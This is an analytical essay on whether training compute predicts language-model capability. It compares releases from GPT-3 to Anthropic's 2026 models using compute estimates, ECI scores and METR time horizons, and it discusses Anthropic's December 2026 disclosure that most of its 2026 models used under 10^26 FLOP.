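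RL can reduce the range of problems a model is able to solve. Cheng and colleagues often found that a trained model was more likely than the original to solve a mathematics problem at the first attempt, but solved fewer problems when allowed 1,024 attempts. On a planning task called BoxNet, however, training raised the share of problems the Qwen model solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. In an analysis of 240 questions, the trained Qwen model mostly concentrated on fewer approaches per question, though about 13% of its answers used an approach that didn't appear in 16 samples from the original model. RL can therefore improve a model's existing skills or enable it to solve new problems, and the overall first-attempt score doesn't distinguish between the two.

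Pretraining loss is a broader measure, since it averages over every subject in the training text, but it has no natural conversion into intelligence. The finding that models with equal losses have equal capabilities shows that the two are related, but not how much capability rises when loss falls by a given amount. Between Gopher and Chinchilla, a fall of 0.06 in loss came with eight more points on MMLU. Chinchilla's formula predicts a slightly larger fall from the next tenfold increase in compute, but it doesn't imply another eight points, and scores on a test with a maximum can't keep rising by equal amounts.

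## Model releases from 2023 to 2025 compared by training compute

Scaling experiments vary compute and keep the method fixed, but successive commercial models usually differ in compute, data, architecture and post-training all at once. These releases still work as rough natural experiments, and they cover a range of compute that academic experiments can't reach. If the size of a training run predicts capability in practice, ranking these models by training compute should at least roughly match ranking them by capability.

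### Estimating undisclosed compute

OpenAI published GPT-3's training compute but not that of GPT-4, GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. Most of its rivals don't publish theirs either, so nearly every comparison relies on estimates by Epoch AI. The estimates for models from the Chinese company DeepSeek are good, because DeepSeek publishes parameter and token counts from which compute can be calculated with little error. Other estimates are based on little evidence. Epoch AI inferred the compute for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that training cost "a few $10M's".

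When Epoch AI has no better evidence of a model's training compute, it infers the figure from benchmark scores, using curves fitted to models with known compute. In a test on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method estimates that GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, only three times as much as GPT-4. These estimates can't be used to test whether compute predicts capability, because the method assumes that it does. A model that scores poorly on benchmarks gets a low compute estimate, however much compute it actually used.

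Evidence about hardware avoids this circular reasoning. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* uses leaked reports to estimate GPT-4's training compute in two ways. Multiplying 280 billion active parameters (those the model uses for each token) by 13 trillion tokens and then by six gives about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Running 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 days at a third of their maximum speed gives about the same total. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI estimates a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's newer H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days. An H100 does about the work of three A100s, so the low ends of both ranges imply about five times GPT-4's compute and the high ends about twenty times. GPT-4.5 is usually described as a tenfold step, which is near the middle of that range.

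The scores in the table come mostly from the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The ECI scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Figures in brackets are confidence ranges. "Mock AIME" is each model's accuracy, as reported by Epoch AI, on a practice version of the AIME mathematics competition. The last column is METR's time horizon. According to *Our latest work*, Epoch AI changed the statistical model behind the ECI in November 2026, so its current scores may differ somewhat from these.

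| Model | Training FLOP | Basis and uncertainty | ECI | Mock AIME | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | 3.1 × 10^23 | Published by OpenAI | – | – | 9 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | Reported chips and duration; 90% interval 0.8–4.4 × 10^25 | 125.8 (115–133) | 1% | 5 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 2.7 × 10^25 | Amodei's remark on cost; benchmark method gives 3.6 × 10^25 | 130 (fixed) | 7% | 19 min |
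| DeepSeek-V3 (Dec 2024; scores for March 2025 update) | 3.4 × 10^24 | Published parameters and tokens; fairly precise | 136.5 (132–139) | 38% | 23 min |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Jan 2025) | 4.0 × 10^24 | V3's figure plus estimated extra training | 139.3 (135–141) | 53% | 27 min |
| Grok 3 (Feb 2025) | 4.6 × 10^26 | Chips, duration and xAI's statements | 138.7 (134–141) | 56% | – |
| GPT-4.5 (Feb 2025) | About 1–4 × 10^26 | Estimated cluster size and duration | 137.2 (131–139) | 38% | – |
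| Llama 4 Behemoth (announced April 2025) | 5.2 × 10^25 | Parameters and tokens; preliminary, training unfinished | – | – | – |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5.0 × 10^26 | Grok 3's pretraining plus RL worth 10–100% of it | 147.4 (145–150) | 84% | 110 min |
| GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | About 6 × 10^25 | Interval 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 | 150 (fixed) | 91% | 137 min |

### GPT-3 to GPT-4

GPT-3 and GPT-4 have done more than any other pair of releases to persuade people that larger training runs produce more capable models. GPT-4 used about 70 times as much training compute as GPT-3, although the uncertainty in the GPT-4 estimate means the ratio could be anywhere from 26 to 140. People usually round it to 100. METR's time horizon rose 36-fold, from 9 seconds for davinci-002, an OpenAI model that stands in for GPT-3, to 5 minutes for GPT-4. GPT-4 also solved 92% of the school math problems in GSM8K.

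Even here, training data and post-training changed along with compute. GPT-3 was trained on too little text for its size, a mistake that Hoffmann and colleagues later corrected, and GPT-4 was reportedly trained on more than 40 times as much. By then OpenAI had also learned to post-train its models on human feedback. METR's tests of the GPT-4 base model showed that post-training alone could quadruple the success rate on multi-step tasks. Some of the 36-fold gain therefore came from using compute more sensibly.

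### GPT-4 to GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as its largest model yet. It was the company's first attempt in two years to show the effect of much more pretraining. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) compares the model's scores with those of GPT-4o, the company's standard model at the time, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high) |
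|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| MMMLU (general knowledge in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |

GPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4o on every test, and it was far ahead of both GPT-4o and o3-mini on factual questions. But o3-mini easily beat GPT-4.5 at mathematics and programming, and tmychow puts its price at about a fiftieth of GPT-4.5's. A single capability score doesn't show this split. Extra pretraining mostly improved knowledge and feel for language, while RL on reasoning improved the skills that customers and forecasters were watching most closely.

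GPT-4.5's price made its reception worse. Lockwood's *GPT-4.5* lists the model at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, against $5 and $15 for GPT-4o. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, suggests in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's much smaller Claude Sonnet of October 2024. Six weeks after the launch, OpenAI announced it would withdraw the model from its API.

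### Large and small runs at different companies

Comparisons between companies are stronger evidence than GPT-4.5 against the claim that larger training runs produce more capable models. Grok 3, the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP, used about 135 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3. The March 2025 update of V3 scored only two ECI points lower than Grok 3, well within the error ranges, and matched GPT-4.5's 38% on the mock AIME. Grok 3 also used 115 times as much compute as DeepSeek-R1, which scored about the same on both measures.

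R1 had an advantage over Grok 3 in these tests because only R1 reasoned at length before answering. DeepSeek built R1 on the original V3 with about 18% more training compute, and accuracy on the mock AIME rose from 16% to 53%. The time horizon rose much less, from 18 minutes to 27, so judging by the mathematics scores alone would overstate the improvement on longer software tasks.

Grok 4 and GPT-5 make a fairer comparison because both are reasoning models and they came out a month apart. Grok 4 used about eight times as much compute on the central estimates, and still 2.5 times as much if GPT-5's compute was at the top of its estimated range. GPT-5 nonetheless scored slightly higher on the ECI, the mock AIME and METR's time horizon, although the two models' time-horizon ranges overlap almost completely. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told Transformer that xAI had "tried to brute force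 their way to a result". If so, the approach worked fairly well, since Grok 4 came close to the best models without what Lohn considers the best algorithms. That fits the effective-compute version of the claim, in which a company can make up for weaker methods with a larger training run.

The gaps between models trained with less compute and those trained with more may look small partly because of benchmark tuning. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, tune them more aggressively to benchmarks, so the ECI may overstate DeepSeek's capability. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* reports Amodei's view that DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older at a good deal less cost, which he considered a normal rate of improvement for the industry. The original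 V3 does have almost exactly the same time horizon as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was released six months earlier and trained with eight times the compute.

Someone who knew only the FLOP figures in early 2025 would have ranked these models' capabilities badly. This doesn't contradict the scaling experiments, which predict that a given recipe does better with more compute.

### GPT-4.5 to GPT-5

Each earlier GPT generation used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, which came out less than six months earlier, but it scored 13 points higher on the ECI and 91% on the mock AIME, compared with 38% for GPT-4.5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* reports a GPQA score of 88.4% for GPT-5 pro, the version that reasons longest, compared with 71.4% for GPT-4.5.

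The most detailed explanation is Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). According to the article, until the autumn of 2024 most language models were trained with about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. Developers then found the RL methods behind reasoning models. With these methods, tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, and took about a hundredth as much additional compute. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pretraining compute tenfold and get the same performance.

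It illustrates this with round numbers. Suppose a model like GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training would give an equally good model, so the final run would cost about a ninth as much. OpenAI could therefore beat GPT-4.5 on useful tasks such as coding and search with a smaller run.

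OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, or post-trained a smaller model until its total compute matched GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI thinks it did neither because post-training is hard to scale up quickly. Post-training takes many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a big model because the model has to work through long practice tasks. It also needs high-quality tasks and data that people have to design and collect. OpenAI was short of time, because Anthropic's models were consistently better at coding and the public had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. Epoch AI believes the company therefore took a smaller model and scaled post-training as far as its data and experiments allowed. Lower serving costs may also have been a motive, but Epoch AI gives this less weight, since OpenAI could have trained a large model and then compressed it into a small one.

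OpenAI's chips were also in short supply. Sam Altman said that OpenAI released GPT-4.5 first to subscribers paying $200 a month, and to others a week later, because it lacked computing capacity (Fortune, 2025). You's estimate for Transformer was that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A run of 10^27 FLOP, roughly what the old trend implied for GPT-5, would have occupied at least 200,000 of them, and probably about half the fleet, for three months. OpenAI needed those chips to serve users and run experiments. He also calculated that releasing a model 100 times larger every two years would require capacity to grow tenfold a year, which he considered unrealistic. A three-year cycle would still require about fivefold growth a year.

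OpenAI was still using more compute overall. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, and concludes that developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5, once experiments are included. The dollar figures are rough, since they come from projections reported by The Information, and the 2024 total includes $2 billion that depends on Epoch AI's guess about how OpenAI spreads research costs over several years. But this uncertainty doesn't matter much, because Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5's final run at somewhat less than $500 million, under a tenth of the 2024 total. GPT-5 is therefore evidence against the claim that capability grows with the size of the final training run, but is compatible with the claim that it grows with total development compute.

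A correlation between training compute and capability across releases is only weak evidence that more compute causes greater capability. A company that doubles its research spending every year will have spent more on each new model than on the last, whether or not the extra spending caused the improvement.

Part of GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.5 probably also comes from inference compute. GPT-5's ECI and mock AIME scores come from its high reasoning setting, while GPT-4.5 answers directly. Longer reasoning can raise mathematics scores with no change in training compute. In Epoch AI's tests, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 22% on the mock AIME without extended reasoning and 58% when it could use up to 64,000 tokens.

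Epoch AI expected the drop in training compute to be brief. RL had started from a small amount of compute, but scaling it further would soon require larger training runs. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, but said that a shortage of pretraining data or RL tasks might prevent this.

### Was scaling over?

Doubts about scaling had spread before GPT-4.5 came out. In late 2024, Bloomberg and The Information reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all disappointed with recent large training runs. According to The Information, OpenAI's Orion, later released as GPT-4.5, improved on earlier models by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, published that December, pointed out that for a year the labs had released small models that performed surprisingly well, but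 no large ones that were dramatically better. GPT-4.5 convinced many people that these doubts were right, including Lockwood, who called it "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws".

OpenAI disagreed. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said in The Decoder's *GPT 4.5 is "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm"* that the company projects each model's performance from that of all its earlier models, and that GPT-4.5 performed as projected for a tenfold increase in compute. OpenAI had an interest in saying so, and Chen gave no projections that outsiders could check.

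On the ECI, InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 post-trained on human feedback, scores 104.6. GPT-4 scores 21 points higher with about 70 times the compute, or 11 to 12 points for each tenfold increase. GPT-4.5 scores 11 points higher than GPT-4 with about ten times the compute, almost exactly the gain the previous step implied. The close match is partly luck, since InstructGPT's score could be anywhere from 80 to 112, and both gains also reflect improvements in method.

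To separate the effect of compute from that of changing methods, tmychow used Meta's Llama 3 family, eight text models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters released within eight months of each other. Methods should have changed little in that time, so differences between the models mostly reflect compute. tmychow extended the trend across these models to GPT-4.5's estimated compute and found that GPT-4.5 performed as well as predicted or better. In Epoch AI's scores, each tenfold increase in compute between the 8-billion and 405-billion models added about 7 ECI points. Extending that trend to GPT-4.5 gives a score of about 133, slightly below its actual score of 137.

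That makes the scaling trend appear to hold, but it is a weak test. GPT-4.5 came out seven months after the largest Llama 3 model, from a company generally thought to have better methods, so it ought to have been above Meta's line. One reader of the post also objected that post-training had become more effective, and perhaps more focused on these benchmarks, so nobody can isolate the effect of pretraining without access to the base models.

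The step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 also involved a smaller increase in compute than earlier generations, about one order of magnitude instead of two, so the logarithmic relation predicts half the gain. Users had already received much of that gain from intermediate releases. By February 2025 they were comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 rather than with the original GPT-4. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that after GPT-4 lost the top place on the ECI in February 2024, the median leader kept it for only about seven weeks. Frequent small improvements make any single release look unimpressive, even if progress over two years is as fast as before.

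Progress over the longer period looks fast. Epoch AI found large improvements both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5. METR's time horizon grew 36-fold in the first step and 25-fold in the second. The benchmark results need more caution. By the time of GPT-5, models were scoring close to 100% on the tests that had separated GPT-3 from GPT-4, so Epoch AI had to use different tests for each step. It deliberately picked tests on which the older model had struggled, which makes a big improvement likely. The time-horizon comparison doesn't have this problem, but it covers mostly software tasks.

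In his August 2025 essay *GPT-5*, the forecaster Wildeford reached a similar view from trends over time. He had predicted a time horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes for GPT-5, and METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes, well inside his margin of error. He concluded that progress was continuing at the pace he already expected, and his median date for AGI was 2033. After OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024, some people thought that RL could be scaled up so quickly that models would leap ahead within the year. Wildeford argued that GPT-5 counted against this optimistic hypothesis because it showed no such leap.

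These replies support different claims. GPT-4.5's results suggest that more pretraining still improves models about as much as it used to. The comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-5 suggests that AI kept improving at its earlier pace, but it gives little support to the idea that the size of training runs set that pace. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, the time horizon doubled about three times for each tenfold increase in training compute. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, it doubled about ten times per tenfold increase on the central estimate, and nearly five times even if GPT-5's run was as large as Epoch AI's interval allows. Forecasters who projected capability by date would have done well in this period, while those who projected it from the size of training runs would have expected much less from GPT-5 unless they had also predicted the change in method.

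The best models mostly did not come from the largest training runs. Epoch AI observes that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, even though the largest runs were growing about fivefold a year.

### Why released models are a biased sample

Companies choose which models to release for commercial reasons, which distorts any scaling trend inferred from their products. Larger models cost more to run. In late 2024, Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus, $15 for the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $4 for the small Claude 3.5 Haiku, according to Understanding AI. Sonnet outperformed the older Opus on a number of benchmarks at a fifth of the price. A company in that position has good reason to focus on mid-sized models, even if a larger one could do more. Releases from 2024 and 2025 therefore show which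 models were worth selling, and may show much less about how good a model the same company could have built.

Serving costs can also favor larger models. Reasoning models use many tokens for each answer, and tmychow argues that it eventually becomes cheaper to run a bigger model that needs fewer of them. RL also has to cover each kind of work customers want, while pretraining improves everything at once. On that view, the preference for small models was temporary.

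Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's output, creates a different problem, because the small model gets some of the benefit of the large training run but its FLOP figure excludes that run. The best-known suspected case is Claude 3.5 Opus, which Anthropic had promised for 2024 before quietly removing the date from its website. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic had finished training the model, that it performed as well as expected for its scale, and that the company was using it to generate training data for Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of selling it. Understanding AI replied that this was compatible with the reports of disappointment. OpenAI had just introduced a $200-a-month subscription, so customers would evidently pay a lot for a much better model, and Anthropic would presumably have sold one if it had one.

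In January 2025, Amodei denied part of this story, writing that no larger or more expensive model had played any role in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to The Decoder, he also said the training had taken place nine to twelve months earlier. That fits the version released in June 2024, so his denial may not cover the improved version released that October. If it covers both, Sonnet is a clear example of a mid-sized training run producing a better model than larger runs did. Otherwise, the October version benefited from a much larger run that its compute figure doesn't include.

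Comparing only released models also leaves out failures. Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025 while still training it, but released only the smaller Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick. Epoch AI judged that Behemoth did not clearly outperform the best models from competing labs, but nobody outside Meta could give it an ECI score or a time horizon because it was never released. If companies tend to shelve large models that disappoint, the released models make the returns to compute look better than they are, but if companies shelve large models because small ones are cheaper to run, the returns look worse. Outsiders rarely know why a model was shelved, and even well-informed ones disagree about Claude 3.5 Opus.

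Comparing models by version number adds another bias. Chen said that OpenAI's model names follow a pattern, with half a version number for each order of magnitude of compute and efficiency gains. GPT-5 broke that pattern if the measure is training compute. Wildeford mentions rumours that OpenAI had considered GPT-4.5, o1 and o3 for the name GPT-5 but found none of them good enough, and Epoch AI also thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5. If OpenAI held the name back until a model seemed good enough, it is less surprising that the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 resembles the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Comparing models by release date avoids this bias, as does including every model rather than only those with whole version numbers.

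## Model releases in 2026 and what is known of their compute

Anthropic and OpenAI released new flagship models every few months in 2026 but published very little about the training runs behind them. The Chinese technology site IT之家 notes that the leading laboratories usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons. The FLOP figures in the table are therefore outsiders' guesses. Scores are easier to find. Those in the table are on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, and come from charts that Anthropic published on 4 December. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes these charts.

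| Model | Date in 2026 | AECI | Guessed training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | – | About 7.5 × 10^25 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April (no public release) | – | About 10^27 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 169.9 | Perhaps 3 × 10^26 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August | 174.6 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 177.4 | Probably above 10^26 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 179.4 | – |
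| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 176.4 | – |

The comparison behind Fable 5.2's three-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra is not quite fair, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one. In *AI #197*, the blogger thezvi found Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways, and kept using Opus 5.5 for most work. Anthropic also had stronger unreleased models. Its best internal model scored 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November, so its public releases lag behind what it can build.

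The table omits several other leading models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was available by June, and GPT-6 Astra came out before GPT-6.2 Astra, but OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used for any of the three. Epoch AI's prediction that GPT-6 would take more training compute than GPT-4.5 has therefore not been checked. The compute used for Google's Gemini 4, also among the strongest public models, is similarly unclear.

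Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in early 2025, the best model scored 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Fable 5.2. That model could use tools, which accounts for some of the difference, but the increase is still very large. Nobody can express it as a gain per tenfold increase in compute without knowing how much compute Fable 5.2 took.

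### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is the 2026 model that people most often cite as proof that larger training runs still produce more capable models. Anthropic announced it on 7 April but kept it from general release because of its skill at hacking. It belongs to a new tier of models larger than Opus, previously Anthropic's largest tier. *AI #172*, by thezvi, reports that the public first got a model of this new tier in June, when Anthropic released Fable 5 with strong safeguards.

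On Anthropic's own chart, Mythos Preview scored roughly 8 points above Opus 4.6, which had come out two months earlier. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months. (The table has no AECI scores for these two models because this chart used a slightly different scale from the December one.) Anthropic also estimated how much its progress had sped up, but the estimate depended heavily on where it split the data. The growth rate had nearly doubled if the faster trend began with Opus 4.5, in late 2025, and more than quadrupled if it began with Opus 4.6. The larger estimate was based on little more than the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

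The announcement dates are also misleading. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June. If so, Mythos already existed in the month Opus 4.6 came out. The two-month gap between the announcements then reflects Anthropic's release schedule more than the time it took to make a better model.

### Was Mythos simply a bigger run?

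Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considered several explanations for the jump. He thought the most likely were that it was a fluke, perhaps with Anthropic catching up after lagging behind, and that Anthropic had increased its training compute by an unusually large amount. Such an increase would bring progress forward without speeding up later progress, because no company can keep increasing compute at that rate.

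The main evidence that Mythos came from a bigger run is its price. A comment on *model size scaling in 2023 2031* lists Opus 4.6 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Todd reports that Mythos cost about five times as much, which suggests a model about five times as large. Prices also depend on profit margins and chip scarcity, so they are at best a rough guide to model size.

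The compute used to train Mythos depends on how much text Anthropic used as well as on the model's size. A model five times larger takes five times the compute if it is trained on the same amount of text, and 25 times if the text also increases fivefold, as the Chinchilla results recommend. Applied to the figure of 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Opus 4.6, these multiples give a range of about 4 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^27 FLOP for Mythos.

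Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed about 10^27, which falls within this range. He based his guess on Anthropic's overall supply of compute. Such a run was certainly feasible, since the minimum of 200,000 chips that You gave Transformer is about a sixth of what Epoch AI estimates Anthropic had at the end of 2025. But most of Anthropic's chips had other uses, so the total supply mainly sets an upper limit on the run's size. Greenblatt's figure was also roughly what the industry's long-run trend implied for early 2026, so a run of that size would not have been unusual for the field, though it may have been for Anthropic.

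In Meta's Llama 3 family, each tenfold increase in compute added about 7 ECI points, which gives a rough idea of how much of the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos a bigger run might explain. If Mythos took 10^27 FLOP and Opus 4.6 took 7.5 × 10^25, the ratio is about 13, and the Llama trend predicts a gain of 8 points. That would account for the whole jump without any improvement in methods. If Mythos took 3 × 10^26, the predicted gain is only about 4 points, or half the jump. These figures combine two versions of the index and two guesses about compute, so they show only that a bigger run could plausibly account for the jump.

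Opus 4.7 adds some support for the view that compute produced Mythos Preview's jump in capability. Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, which is from its smaller tier, nine days after Mythos Preview. It scored about 1 point above the company's earlier trend, while Mythos Preview scored nearly 6 points above it. If general improvements in method had produced the jump, one might expect Opus 4.7 to show some of it too. But Anthropic may have built Opus 4.7 on an older pretrained model that couldn't benefit from the latest pretraining methods, so better pretraining could still explain the jump.

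Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos to human research done without significant help from AI. This counts against the idea that AI systems were already speeding up their own development enough to produce Mythos, but it doesn't show whether the researchers had found a more efficient way to train or had worked out how to train a much larger model. Anthropic gave outside reviewers some further detail but didn't publish it, calling it "research-sensitive".

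### Catching up, or doing well on Anthropic's own tests

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, makes the most detailed case that Anthropic was catching up. OpenAI's best models began improving about twice as fast on the ECI in 2024, around the time the company introduced reasoning models. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's best models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale RL on reasoning caused both speed-ups. OpenAI pulled ahead after its speed-up. But Anthropic had originally been improving slightly faster than OpenAI, so doubling its rate made it the faster of the two, which would explain how it caught up and took the lead.

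This account fits the public scores, but it explains a change in Anthropic's trend better than it explains why one model scored so far above that trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that the public models alone can look like a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace, but he thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that reading.

Another possibility is that Anthropic's index exaggerated the jump. AECI includes internal benchmarks that outsiders can't see, and Todd's best guess is that it gives more weight to coding and long tasks than the public ECI does. A company that works hardest on the skills it measures will score well on its own index. Todd was at first somewhat reassured by outside estimates that put Mythos on trend on the public ECI, but a reader pointed out that these were only Anthropic's scores converted to the public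 scale, so they weren't a second measurement. The conversion does allow a comparison with OpenAI's and Google's models, and Mythos looks less exceptional beside them. This supports the explanation that Anthropic was catching up more than the explanation that its scores were inflated.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR, an outside evaluator, found Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Opus 4.6 already had a time horizon of about 14 hours, so the result confirms only a small improvement. Todd estimated from AECI scores that the actual figure for Mythos Preview was about 40 hours, but METR's longest task took 30 hours, so its tests could not confirm that estimate.

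Dawn Song's team tested Fable 5, from the same class as Mythos, on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of real projects from 55 occupations. Fable 5 performed about as well as GPT-5.5 and Composer 2.5, a coding model, but it cost about $15.70 per task, compared with $3.80 for GPT-5.5 and $1.33 for Composer. A larger model evidently doesn't always perform better. OpenAI's Noam Brown objects to such comparisons more generally because many scores keep rising as a model uses more compute on each problem. He wants developers to report how much they used. Without that figure, a reader can't tell how much of a high score comes from training and how much from inference compute.

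A larger training run, probably combined with better training methods, seems the best explanation for Mythos's capabilities. But the evidence for the run's size is indirect, and Anthropic's later disclosures show how wrong inferences from such evidence can be.

### Anthropic's disclosure of 4 December

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many considerably less. Some of these models advanced the frontier of capabilities when they were released. McCandlish also said that people usually overestimate how much compute Anthropic's models need, and that the figures include reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong.

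The word "most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who regularly estimates the size of AI models, pointed out in reply to backslashN that Anthropic's statement is consistent with the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, using more than 10^26 FLOP. He thinks Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5, used less. So the disclosure doesn't rule out the guess of 10^27 for Mythos. If every Mythos and Fable model exceeded 10^26, the frontier models below it must have come from the Opus tier. Opus 4.6 is the obvious candidate, since Anthropic said that Opus 4.7 did not advance the frontier.

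Even so, the disclosure is a serious problem for the claim that larger training runs produce more capable models. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 seven months after Grok 4 and, if Nesov is right, trained it with about a seventh as much compute. Yet Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 14 hours, while Grok 4's was less than two. Part of that gap reflects Anthropic's focus on coding, which helps on METR's tasks. But a forecaster relying on the trend in training compute would have expected the larger run to produce the better model.

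Kaplan's explanation, according to 机器之心, is that better algorithms have driven most of the growth in capability over the past few years, so training compute is now a much less informative measure of a model than its pretraining loss. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos, broadly agrees, attributing perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress to algorithms. Kaplan also suggests that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and RL use so much of it. His position is close to the total-compute version of the claim.

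Opus 5.5, which belongs to a smaller tier than Fable, scored 177.4 in September, a month after the latest Fable model scored 174.6. Nesov infers from its low pretraining loss that new methods helped it about as much as tripling the compute would have. He also suspects that Fable 5.2, which retook the lead in November, is Fable 5 with further training and without those methods. If he is right, better methods let Opus overtake a larger tier, and Fable then regained the lead through more compute.

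Further training of an old model also makes it unclear what counts as a "training run". A developer could count all the compute used since the model's training began, or only the compute added for the latest version. This choice could determine whether the model is above or below 10^26 operations.

Anthropic had its own reasons to publish the figure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to identify the models subject to their strictest safety obligations, and since June Anthropic had been urging legislators to lower it to 10^25. McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company believes it trains more efficiently, according to IT之家. A reputation for efficiency was also useful to Anthropic because it had gone public two weeks earlier. Neither motive makes the figure less credible, but Anthropic's belief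 that it is more efficient is partly a guess because it can't see its rivals' training data.

Anthropic still seems to be planning larger runs. It has postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment first. Nesov guesses that this run will use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which would be at least 15 times the compute of most of the year's Claude models. If the guess is right, Anthropic expects a much larger run to be worth the money even though it could stay competitive without one.

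### Why outsiders guessed too high

In an earlier correction, in March 2025, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model", according to a note posted by Willison (2025). The company put the training cost at a few tens of millions of dollars and added that later models would be much bigger. Many people apparently took the remark about later models to mean that all the Claude models of 2026 would be well above 10^26 FLOP.

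Nesov's estimate for the Opus 4 models shows how the error can arise. He worked backwards from their price, using assumptions about Anthropic's profit margin and how fully it used its chips when serving customers. This gave him about 650 billion active parameters and a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After the disclosure, he lowered the size to about 450 billion and assumed less training text per parameter. He also assumed that Anthropic had trained in a 16-bit number format instead of an 8-bit one.

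The number format matters because an older Nvidia chip performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. Two runs that use the same chips for the same time can therefore differ twofold in FLOP. Nesov halved his estimate of the chips involved, from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000, and the change of format halved the FLOP again, so his final figure was a quarter of the original. FLOP totals are harder to compare when developers don't say which format they used.

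Estimates of training compute inferred from benchmark scores will be too high for any company with better methods. Estimates based on a company's total supply of chips will also be too high if the company uses more of those chips than expected for experiments. In both cases, a company that gets more out of its compute will look like one that used more, and the scaling trend will look stronger than it is.

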